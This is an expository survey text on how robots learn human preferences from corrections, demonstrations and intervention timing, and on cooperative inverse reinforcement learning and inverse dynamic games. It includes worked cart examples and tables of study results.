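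The comparison also showed a problem with updating at every time step. With its original features, Bajcsy and colleagues' method partly unlearned the preferred distance from the obstacle, and the weights it had learned 45% of the way through the movement reproduced the demonstration better than its final weights. Because the person had slowed down near the obstacle, the demonstrated and planned positions no longer matched in time, and later updates responded to this mismatch. Avaei and colleagues avoid the problem by waiting for the whole demonstration, but planning then takes up to two minutes. In their user study, 14 people who chose their own preferences spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding the arm before they were satisfied.

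### Which object did the person mean?

A push usually changes several features at once. Suppose a laptop and a cup stand side by side, and the person drags the arm away from both. If the two distance features rise by the same amount, the update raises both weights equally, even if the person cares only about the laptop. More pushes of the same kind will keep raising both weights equally.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person corrects the scene instead of the robot's movement. The robot replays a movement while the person moves objects until the movement becomes acceptable. The robot's speed, posture and path stay the same, so only the moved objects can explain why the movement became acceptable. A neural network uses these edits to learn a cost that falls steadily as the scene goes from unacceptable to acceptable. The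 network can therefore learn a feature that the robot did not have before.

Ngui and colleagues tested the method with a laptop the robot should avoid and a harmless cup beside it. When they corrected the robot's movement, every model they trained assigned a high cost to the area where both objects had stood. When they moved the laptop instead, a model that represented each object by its position relative to the robot's hand learned a cost close to the true cost. Two models that also represented relations between objects made the high-cost area too wide. An earlier method, whose input contained less information about the scene, did not link the cost to the laptop.

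This is direct evidence that edits can resolve an ambiguity that pushes cannot. However, the researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet run a user study. Other people might edit a scene less precisely, or move a laptop for reasons unrelated to the robot.

### Adding demonstrations and rankings

A person can also guide the arm through the whole task, or watch it try and say which attempt was better. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, turn all three kinds of feedback into comparisons between two trajectories. The probability that the person prefers ξ to ξ′ is

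exp R(ξ) / (exp R(ξ) + exp R(ξ′))

This preference model is the noisily rational model with two options, so it needs no integral over trajectories. The robot compares a demonstration with randomly deformed copies of it, and a corrected stretch of movement with both the stretch it replaced and deformed copies of the correction. A ranking already contains pairs to compare. Training raises the probability of all these preferences together. The reward R is a neural network, so the designer does not have to choose features.

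The cart example shows why the deformed copies matter. Suppose the person corrects a push of 0.5 to 0.75, and the robot compares only these two. Under the cart's reward, the corrected push is better by 0.1875θ − 0.3125, so raising θ always improves the fit. Adding a comparison with a push of 1 limits θ, because at a very high θ, reaching the mark would be better than the person's choice of 0.75. The best fit is then θ ≈ 9.7, still more than three times the true value.

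The robot trains three networks on the same feedback to measure its uncertainty. It can then show the person two trajectories that the networks confidently rank in different orders, and ask which is better. It plans with trajectory optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, which would involve a lot of trial and error close to a person.

Mehta and Losey first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who each gave six inputs per task. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings led to lower regret than six inputs of one or two kinds. The method also had lower regret than three other methods that started without features. It did not differ significantly from a Bayesian method that knew the relevant features (p = 0.548), although a test this small could miss a moderate difference. Part of the gain may come from the order of the feedback. The robot received all its demonstrations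 before it learned anything, but it learned after each correction, so the next correction could address the remaining errors.

In a study with 15 people, each person taught a robot arm one of three tasks using four methods. On all three tasks, the combined method had lower regret than both adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and a method developed for Atari games that uses demonstrations and rankings. It significantly outperformed behaviour cloning only on the task of staying away from the person. Participants rated it as the best learner but not as easier to teach. Only the combined method received all three kinds of feedback, so the study cannot separate the benefit of combining feedback from that of the new training method.

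### The moment the person steps in

People also reveal something by when they push. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 120 people as they supervised an arm that put shapes into coloured holes. The participants made 3,585 corrections. The researchers trained a network to predict when a person would first intervene, given the robot's planned path and a candidate goal. If all the goals are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

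p(goal | time, path) ∝ p(time | goal, path)

The robot therefore gives more weight to goals that would make the person likely to intervene at that moment. Wang and colleagues combined this estimate with one based on where the person grasped the gripper and how they first moved it.

For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, the combined estimate was more accurate than either estimate alone. When the researchers included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. Timing also did not help after the person let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. Timing is therefore most useful for a robot that has to respond before a correction ends, but many participants waited until the robot had almost finished to intervene.

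The network used seven features of the robot's motion, including how directly the robot was heading for the goal and how clearly its path revealed that goal. It predicted interventions better than a network that used only path efficiency, the measure earlier work often used when applying the noisily rational model. People seem to step in for several reasons, so a robot that attributes every intervention to an inefficient path may draw the wrong conclusion.

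In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from the same study to learn how people value the robot's behaviour from moment to moment. One version of their method assumes that this value falls at every step before the person intervenes, and another assumes that it rises to a peak and then falls. The other two assume that the corrected path is better than the rest of the robot's plan, either on average or at each of 30 matching points. The table shows each version's errors. The goal error is the KL divergence from a target distribution centred on the true goal.

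| Assumption | Goal error | Error in predicting the time of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Value falls before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Value peaks, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Corrected path is better on average | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path is better point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |

What people do after they intervene predicts their goal better than what happens beforehand, but what happens beforehand better predicts when they will intervene. A model that combined two value functions, one for each side of the intervention, did well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the best single version on either. It did about as well with people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald trained the value functions using the true goals, so the results show that corrections contain enough information to find a goal, but not that the learned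 values match the person's own.

### Carrying an object together

When a person and a robot carry something together, they are in contact the whole time, so a force no longer means that the robot has made a mistake. In *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation*, van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger (2024) studied people and a robot arm moving a clothes hanger together between three supports. The robot had to infer which support the person was heading for and learn how they liked to get there, such as by moving down before moving across.

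After each trip, the robot goes through three steps:

1. It adjusts the person's reward weights with one maximum-entropy gradient step, using the features of the observed route minus those the model expected.
2. It predicts how a person with this reward would act for each possible support, given the robot's latest policy.
3. It plans its own policy around these predictions.

The first step leaves out any loops in the route. Otherwise, a detour the robot caused by pulling the wrong way would look like something the person wanted.

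The robot also has its own reward, which falls by 1 if the person counteracts its action and by 0.33 if it waits when it could have helped. If it considers only the next step, it should wait whenever the chance of a wrong move is above about a third, such as at a junction where two supports are equally likely. During the trip, it updates the probability of each support from the person's actions, allowing for a 5% chance at each step that the person has changed their mind.

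van der Spaa and colleagues compared this robot, the Learner, with an Imitator that repeats what the person last did at the same point after leaving the same support. The 24 participants chose their own routes and made nine trips with each robot. The researchers also ran plain maximum-entropy inference on the Learner's recordings. This version adopts the person's reward as its own and assumes that both partners will take matching actions. No participant used it directly.

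The Learner chose more correct actions than the Imitator on most trips and made no more wrong moves than the alternatives. The Imitator did better on the third trip, the only one that repeated the previous trip from the same support. Participants said that the Learner made the task easier (p = 0.006) and better supported where they wanted to go (p = 0.007). But it did not reduce the force they used, which was generally higher when either robot was more active, even if its actions were correct, perhaps because its straight-line movements felt unnatural.

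In simulation, the partners moved a wheel between a rack and two stands. The Learner settled on a good policy within four to eight trips, while the Imitator kept choosing the wrong stand or rack about half the time at junctions in the route. Plain maximum entropy took longer to reach the Imitator's level on a direct route and did slightly worse on a route with a detour. When van der Spaa and colleagues raised the waiting penalty far enough, the Learner also began to guess at the junction and lost most of its advantage. Its earlier caution therefore depended on the penalty the designer chose as well as on what it had learned about the person.

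These comparisons do not show how much the robot gains from keeping its own reward separate from the person's, because the plain version also had a much cruder way of guessing the destination. The researchers acknowledge that a better one would improve its results. Both methods had trouble learning one action in the detour because the features could not express it. The learning took place on a coarse map, with 24 states for the hanger and 36 for the wheel, while a separate controller handled the continuous forces between them.

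## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The robot that carried a clothes hanger learned from people who were just doing the task. People who know that a robot is learning may instead exaggerate their actions to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the person and the robot are on the same team.

### One reward, known only to the person

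Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a Markov game in which a person and a robot share a single reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. The robot can't see the reward.

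In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted their reward would try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward in the cooperative game avoids this, because the robot does well only when the person gets coffee. The person also has a reason to teach the robot, since a better-informed robot increases the reward for both of them. A shared reward suits a robot built to help one person, but not a car and a pedestrian trying to get to different places.

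### Turning two players into one planner

Games in which the players have private information are generally very hard to solve. This one is easier because only θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ but can instruct both players. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "push by 0.5 if θ = 1 and by 0.8 if θ = 3". The coordinator then sees the push and updates the probability of each value of θ.

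This leaves a single planner with a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state combines the world state with θ. An optimal robot therefore needs to remember only the current world state and its posterior over θ.

The coordinator still has a huge number of rules to choose from. With ten possible pushes, there are 100 rules for two values of θ and ten billion for ten values. If pushes are continuous, there are infinitely many. The solution also assumes the person and the robot have agreed on their strategies in advance, which real people and robots rarely do.

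### Why the best action is not the best lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes many more. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person can make two of either or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who considers only their own items makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

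The cart example works the same way. Suppose the person pushes one cart and the robot then pushes ten more by itself. The robot considers θ = 1 and θ = 3 equally likely and assumes, as before, that the person is noisily rational with β = 1. After a push of u, the log-odds in favour of θ = 3 are

½ log 2 + ¼ − 2(u − 1)²

The most informative push for a person with θ = 3 is therefore 1. The robot acts on its average estimate of θ, and the last column shows the resulting losses.

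| Person's push | Probability of θ = 3 | Reward the person gives up | Reward lost on each robot push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.616 | 0 | 0.0141 |
| 0.77 | 0.620 | 0.002 | 0.0137 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.25 | 0.0117 |
| 1.25 | 0.616 | 1 | 0.0141 |

Pushing all the way to the mark lowers the person's reward by 0.25 and reduces the loss on each robot push by about 0.0025, so it would take about 100 robot pushes to break even. A slight exaggeration is worthwhile after far fewer pushes, because the reward is almost flat near the best push. Moving a little further therefore loses almost no reward but still gives the robot some information. With ten robot pushes remaining, the best compromise is about 0.77.

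A person with θ = 1 has more reason to teach. Ignoring what the robot learns, their best push is 0.5, but this leaves the robot slightly favouring the wrong value, θ = 3, with a probability of 0.52. If they push by only 0.25, they give up 0.125 on that push but raise the probability of θ = 1 to 0.63, which reduces the combined loss over all eleven pushes from 0.59 to 0.49.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

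Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching on a discrete grid, where a simulated person steered a robot for the first half of an episode. The robot inferred the reward with maximum-entropy inference, then started from a random square and acted alone. A person acting for their own sake went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teaching person chose the path τ that maximised

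θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of features along the path, φ_θ is the list the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much the person cares about teaching. In an example with two areas of high reward, this path visited both.

Across 500 random rewards, with three or ten features, teaching led to significantly lower regret and more accurate reward weights. It worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects nearly perfect behaviour can't distinguish rewards that share the same best path. The test favoured teaching because the simulated person knew exactly how the robot would learn, and the robot never had to handle continuous movement.

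### A robot that expects to be taught

In the navigation test, the robot didn't know that the person was teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let the robot take teaching into account. They call a person who teaches through their actions pedagogic, and a robot that interprets actions as teaching pragmatic. The person is still noisily rational, but the value Q of an action now depends on the robot's belief b:

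π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) b(θ)

The first line gives the person's choice, and the second gives the robot's new belief. The two lines are circular because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step to look for a pair of mutually consistent policies.

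In the cart example, suppose the robot expects a person with θ = 1 to aim for 0.25 and a person with θ = 3 to aim for 0.77, with the same spread as before. A push of 0.77 raises the probability of θ = 3 to 0.71, compared with 0.62 for a robot that does not expect teaching. The person could then adjust their push to suit this interpretation, and the robot could adjust again, until neither had a reason to change.

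Fisac and colleagues tested their solution on a simulated kitchen. In one example, the person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that they want soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot, which assumes that the person is not teaching, sees the same actions and fails to work out the recipe. With four possible recipes, the pairs succeeded this often:

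| Person's rationality | Literal robot, person not teaching | Pragmatic robot, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The game may have more than one consistent solution. The human and the robot do equally well whether pressing a blue button means "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red object", as long as they agree on the meaning. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the equations don't guarantee that the robot will choose the same one.

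### Cheaper planning

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coordinator's long list of rules. Since the person knows θ, the planner can compute the person's best action for each θ once it has a candidate plan for the robot, so it doesn't need to evaluate any other rule. With three actions for each player and three recipes, this reduces the choices at each step from 81 to 3.

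The time saved grows quickly with the number of recipes. For two recipes, exact planning took 4.4 seconds with the old update and 0.07 seconds with the new one. For three, the times were 394.5 and 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six in 0.31 seconds. The new update also works with a noisily rational person, because it can assign a probability to each action instead of assuming the person takes the best one.

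In one of these solutions, the person makes tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would be a waste for someone cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the person doesn't want soup. In simulations with four recipes, teams succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught, even if the person was noisy. When the person did not teach, success fell to about 70% for a rational person and 40% for a noisy one.

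### Guessing what the robot believes

To teach a robot well, a person has to know its current belief. The solutions above assume this knowledge, but in practice the person has to guess the belief from the robot's actions. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Shi and colleagues, adds this guess to the model. The simulated person uses particle filtering, keeping 100 candidates for the robot's belief. After each robot action, they give more weight to the candidates that predicted it, then draw a new set of 100 in proportion to the weights.

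Li and colleagues measured how long the person's estimate took to match the robot's actual belief in the kitchen task. It took about 80 steps with β = 10, 140 with β = 5 and 260 with β = 1. With β = 0.5 the estimate never settled, because the person's actions were too random for the robot to learn anything from them. The method also earned more reward than three alternatives in the larger kitchens.

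The robot did not always learn the right reward, even when the person knew its belief. It ended up less sure of the true preference when the person's rationality, β, was 10 than when it was 5. Li and colleagues suggest that very rational people teach less well, although Fisac and colleagues found that success kept rising with rationality. With only ten runs per setting, the difference between the two β values may be due to chance. To simplify planning, the robot also assumes that the person's estimate of its belief is already correct. This assumption is least accurate early on, when the robot has the most to learn. Even 80 steps would be a lot to ask of a user.

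### Choosing situations that reveal the reward

The robot can also make the person's ordinary behaviour more informative. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a game in which the robot and the person still share a reward. The robot commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the person sees it and responds. By choosing its policy, such as which doors to open in a maze, the robot designs the environment in which the person acts.

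If the person responds perfectly, each response rules out the rewards under which another response would have been better. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the robot can create any dynamics, there is an environment in which the person's response leaves only the true reward, up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. But the right environment depends on the true reward, so the robot can't choose it in advance. It can still check a guess at the reward by building the environment that would confirm it. The proof also assumes that the robot sees the person's whole policy, including what they would do in states they never reach.

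Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the approach on a cart in a maze of 7 × 7 squares. At each step the robot unlocked two of the four doors around the cart, and a simulated person tried to move it towards three hidden rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. After a few episodes in different mazes, the robot's regret was well below that of a method that learned from the person's response to only one maze. Using different mazes also helped when the simulated person was noisy and the robot did not know β and saw only the person's path. More demonstrations in the same maze also improved the estimate, but by less. The researchers leave continuous spaces to future work.

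### Tests with people and continuous actions

Experiments on the cooperative game have mostly used simulated people and small sets of actions. Fisac and colleagues note that the theory extends to continuous sets, but they used finite ones to keep the computation manageable. Malik and colleagues describe applications in the continuous real world as still far off. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used small grids and about ten or fewer possible rewards. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but it doesn't address continuous actions such as pushes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for the person and the robot to each learn a near-optimal policy over repeated rounds, but it also assumes finite sets of actions.

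Bajcsy and colleagues' study of people correcting a robot arm is probably the closest physical test of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but the robot interpreted each push as if the person were not trying to teach it.

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants that one was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would only watch. The pragmatic student did significantly better than the observer when there were five possible recipes, but about the same when there were two, three or four. Overall, the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student, although its label may have influenced them. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, which suggests that some people teach without being asked.

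### What if people do not teach?

A pragmatic robot can make serious mistakes when the person isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When the person takes the pavement, a literal robot that started with even odds assigns a probability of two-thirds to grass being forbidden. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden because it assumes the person is teaching, and it may well be wrong.

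Milli and Dragan prove that, for any game with a shared payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. A teaching person with a pragmatic robot
2. A teaching person with a literal robot
3. A non-teaching person with a literal robot
4. A non-teaching person with a pragmatic robot

A robot that expects a teacher is the best possible partner for a teacher, so this pair does at least as well as a teacher with a literal robot, which expects a non-teacher. By definition, teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it. The literal robot is also the best possible partner for a non-teacher, so it does at least as well with one as a robot that expects a teacher. It is therefore safer to mistake a teacher for a non-teacher than the reverse.

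Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom had been asked to teach, on grids with three colours of tile that could each be safe or dangerous. The literal robot identified the reward slightly more often even when people were teaching, but the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan think this is because people differ in how much they teach. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

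Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small tower. The next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. If the robot initially gives A a probability of b, a block at the side raises this to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot thinks the person is. A starting probability of 0.3 rises to only 0.46, so the robot builds B whatever the person does. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so it builds A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning finds an optimal solution for a class of games like this one.

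The reply shows that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, but the drawback that Milli and Dragan identified remains. Suppose 30% of people want A and 70% want B. The literal robot always builds B, so it fails 30% of the time. The pragmatic robot never fails with people who teach, but it fails 35% of the time with non-teachers, because those who want B put the block at the side half the time. Here the pragmatic robot is better if more than about one person in seven teaches. This threshold would differ for other tasks, and the pilot study was too small to show how many people teach.

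### What if the person does not know the reward?

The cooperative game also assumes that the person knows θ, but people often have to try something to find out whether they like it. Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of someone who likes either tea or coffee but doesn't yet know which. The right drink gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the reward is 0.1 lower if the person makes the drink themselves. If the person knew their preference, the robot should let them choose on the first day and make the same drink from then on. If they don't know it, their first choice is a guess, so copying it gives an average reward of only 0.5 a day. The robot should instead make a drink on the first day, let the person choose on the second, and copy that choice afterwards, which gives a reward of 1 a day from the third day on.

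The coordinator argument no longer works here, because the robot has to track what the person has learned as well as what they like. Chan recovers a version of it by limiting how much the person can remember, but this makes the planning problem larger.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a repeated choice between four options with unknown chances of a reward. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person suggested an option and the robot decided which one to use. Only the person saw the result. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

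| How the person learns | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a reward, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

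A robot can help people who are still learning, even though it never sees the reward. A person who repeats an option after a reward and otherwise switches learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because each suggestion they make shows whether the last option produced a reward. The almost optimal learner gained nothing from help, partly because the robot's training was only approximate.

In four of the five cases, it was harmful to assume that the person already knew the reward. It could also be harmful to assume the wrong kind of learning, and the learners were simple simulations. Chan and colleagues therefore call for research into how people actually learn what they like.

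## Inference when the person and the robot influence each other

A pedestrian and a self-driving car have different rewards, unlike the players of the cooperative game, and each changes course in response to the other. If the car's model of the pedestrian omits the car's own influence, the car can infer the wrong reward for the pedestrian.

### How the robot's own push biases the estimate

Suppose the robot adds a push of 0.4 to each of the person's pushes, and the person knows this. The person's reward becomes

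r(u) = −θ(u + 0.4 − 1)² − u²

The best push is now 0.6θ/(1 + θ), or 0.45 for θ = 3. The variance is still 0.125 because the robot's push doesn't change how sharply the reward curves.

If the robot fits θ as though the person had moved the cart alone, it looks for a θ that explains an average squared distance of 0.125 + 0.55² = 0.4275 between the person's push and 1:

0.4275 = 1/(2(1 + θ)) + 1/(1 + θ)²

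The solution is θ ≈ 1.22 instead of the true value of 3, even with unlimited data. The robot mistakes the effect of its own help for the person's lack of interest in the mark. If it later pushes the cart alone for the person, it will push by 0.55 instead of 0.75, which lowers the person's reward by 0.16. A robot that gets in the way overestimates θ instead. If it pulls the cart back by 0.4, the person pushes by 1.05 on average and the estimate rises to 4.38.

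Including the robot's push removes the bias. The average squared distance between the cart and the mark is 0.1475, and the equation becomes

0.1475 = 1/(2(1 + θ)) + 0.36/(1 + θ)²

which gives θ = 3. This correction is easy because the robot's push is fixed. If the robot chooses its push according to what it expects from the person, and the person does the same, the model has to predict both pushes together.

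### Markov games and equilibrium

In a Markov game, the next state and both players' rewards depend on what both players do. The person's reward is r_H(s, a_H, a_R), and the robot's is r_R(s, a_H, a_R). Each player's best policy depends on the other's, so the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

To turn the cart into a game, let the robot choose a push v and give it the reward −ψ(u + v − 1)² − v². The person's best response is u = θ(1 − v)/(1 + θ), and the robot's is v = ψ(1 − u)/(1 + ψ). Solving the two together gives

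u = θ/(1 + θ + ψ) and v = ψ/(1 + θ + ψ)

With θ = 3 and ψ = 8/3, the person pushes by u = 0.45 and the robot by v = 0.4, as before. Solving the inverse problem gives θ = u/(1 − u − v).

In longer games, the equilibrium depends on what the players can react to. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start. In a feedback equilibrium, each player chooses a policy that responds to the current state, which is usually more realistic for a pedestrian watching a car.

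Real people don't play exact equilibria, so Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, define a noisy version. Written with rewards instead of costs, the person's policy is

π_H(a_H | s) ∝ exp(E[Q_H(s, a_H, a_R)])

where the average is over the robot's possible actions, because the players choose at the same time. The robot's policy has the same form. Mehr and colleagues prove that this is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player also earns a bonus for the entropy of their own policy. Their definition of Q leaves out the bonus from later steps, although the proof needs it. The difference disappears when the players' randomness doesn't depend on the state, as in games with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards. In those games, the policies are Gaussian and have the same means as in the noise-free game, so noisy cart players still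 push by 0.45 and 0.4 on average.

### Fitting two rewards at once

*Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) describes two common shortcuts for inferring rewards from traffic. One treats other road users as moving obstacles that never react. The other assumes that a single "brain" controls everyone and maximises a shared reward. The published version, *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021), avoids both by extending Levine and Koltun's local approximation to games.

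Each player treats the others as a part of the environment that acts at random according to known policies. For candidate reward weights, the algorithm does the following:

1. It approximates each player's reward by a quadratic, and the dynamics by a linear function, around the recorded movement.
2. Starting at the last step, it solves a set of linear equations for all the players' average actions, and uses the curvature of each reward to find the spread.
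3. It updates each player's value function and moves back one step.
4. After reaching the first step, it calculates the likelihood of the recorded actions and adjusts the weights to increase it.

Fitting the rewards this way requires no reinforcement learning. Steps 1 to 3 took about 0.16 seconds for 500 data points on one processor core.

The researchers tested the method on simulated pairs with known rewards. In the first test, two agents crossed each other's paths, and the only unknowns were the weights for how strongly each disliked being close to the other. Both true weights were −8. The two-agent method estimated −7.1 and −7.3. The single-agent method, which treats the other agent as an obstacle, did only slightly worse, with estimates of −6.1 and −6.3.

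The method failed when one agent was trying to influence the other. In the second test, a follower was rewarded for being near a leader, and the leader was rewarded when the follower was near a certain place, so the leader went there to draw the follower. The table shows the absolute values of the weights.

| Weight | True value | Two-agent, quadratic attraction | Single-agent, quadratic attraction | Two-agent, Gaussian attraction | Single-agent, Gaussian attraction |
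|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's dislike of accelerating | 10 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Leader's dislike of speed | 10 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Follower's dislike of accelerating | 10 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Follower's dislike of speed | 10 | 10.3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Follower's attraction to the leader | 10 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Leader's wish to have the follower at the goal | 25 | 23.9 | 0 | 34.3 | 0 |

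The single-agent method can't learn the leader's goal, because in its model nothing the leader does affects the follower. It then distorts the other weights to explain the movement. The two-agent method came close to the true values when the rewards were quadratic. When the follower's attraction was Gaussian, the method overestimated the leader's goal by 37%, even though the fitted model predicted new movements almost as well as the true one. Neumeyer and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the quadratic approximation and to the coarse grid they used to generate the data. The simulated agents also followed the noisily rational model exactly, but people may not.

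### Inverse games in driving and shared control

Control engineers call the problem of recovering several players' rewards from their joint behaviour an inverse dynamic game. Mehr and colleagues solve it by matching features. They calculate the noisy equilibrium for the current weights, adjust one player's weights according to the difference between the demonstrated and expected features, then recalculate the equilibrium and move on to the next player. Each adjustment would follow the likelihood gradient if the other players' policies stayed fixed, but those policies change too, so the single-agent argument doesn't guarantee that the whole procedure converges.

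On recorded traffic, the method predicted drivers' behaviour more accurately than standard single-agent inference. It was nearly as accurate as an established model of how one car follows another, which traffic researchers had designed by hand. The drivers' true rewards were unknown, so the test could not check whether the method had recovered them.

The robot also has to know which kind of equilibrium it is observing. In *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019) derive separate methods for open-loop equilibria, feedback equilibria and Pareto-efficient cooperation, in which no player can do better without making another worse off. They also give conditions under which each method is unbiased.

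Another difficulty is that a car's sensors don't capture everything other drivers do. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) addresses this, with a five-car highway as its main example.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the cart game, overestimating the person's average push by 0.03 raises the estimate θ = u/(1 − u − v) from 3 to 4. The standard error of that average is still about 0.03 after 140 pushes. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) derives probabilistic bounds on such errors when the players' policies are estimated from a limited number of trajectories. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) estimates the amount of noise together with the reward weights, which is useful for modelling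 people because their variability is rarely known beforehand.

Even a perfect record may not determine the reward. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) simulates a driver and an automated system that turn the same steering wheel. The driver's reward puts less weight on staying in the lane than the automation's does, and more on effort. Restricting the form of the rewards reduced the number of possible solutions, but the method still identified the wrong reward. The cart game has a similar ambiguity. If the person also dislikes seeing the robot push hard, their own push stays the same because they can't change the robot's push in a single simultaneous move, so the dislike can't be inferred from any number of such games.

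Two papers published in September 2026 extend these methods towards practical use. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* adds constraints that the players share, such as avoiding collisions, and studies how well inferred rewards transfer when the dynamics change slightly. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* models a person and a robot controlling the same nonlinear system, and estimates the person's imperfectly rational behaviour during the task.

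### When the person is still learning about the robot

An equilibrium model assumes the person knows how the robot will behave, but someone meeting a robot for the first time has to learn this. Suppose the robot adds 0.4 to the cart's movement but the person expects only 0.2. The person then pushes by 0.6 on average, and a robot that assumes they expected 0.4 estimates θ at 3.62.

Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, correct for this with an algorithm called N-PACE. Each player estimates the other's reward and tracks what the other currently believes about the player's own reward. The robot predicts the person's next action using the person's estimate of the robot's reward instead of the robot's true reward. After seeing the action, the robot updates its estimate of the person's reward, and it updates its model of the person's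 beliefs based on what the person just saw the robot do.

In one simulation, two cars approached an intersection without knowing how aggressive the other was. Soltanian and Zhang ran 300 versions with different levels of aggressiveness.

| What each car assumes or does | Collisions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Knows the other car's reward | 0 |
| Assumes that the other car already knows its reward | 12 |
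| Tracks what the other car has learned | 4 |
| Tracks this and also acts to reveal its own reward | 0 |

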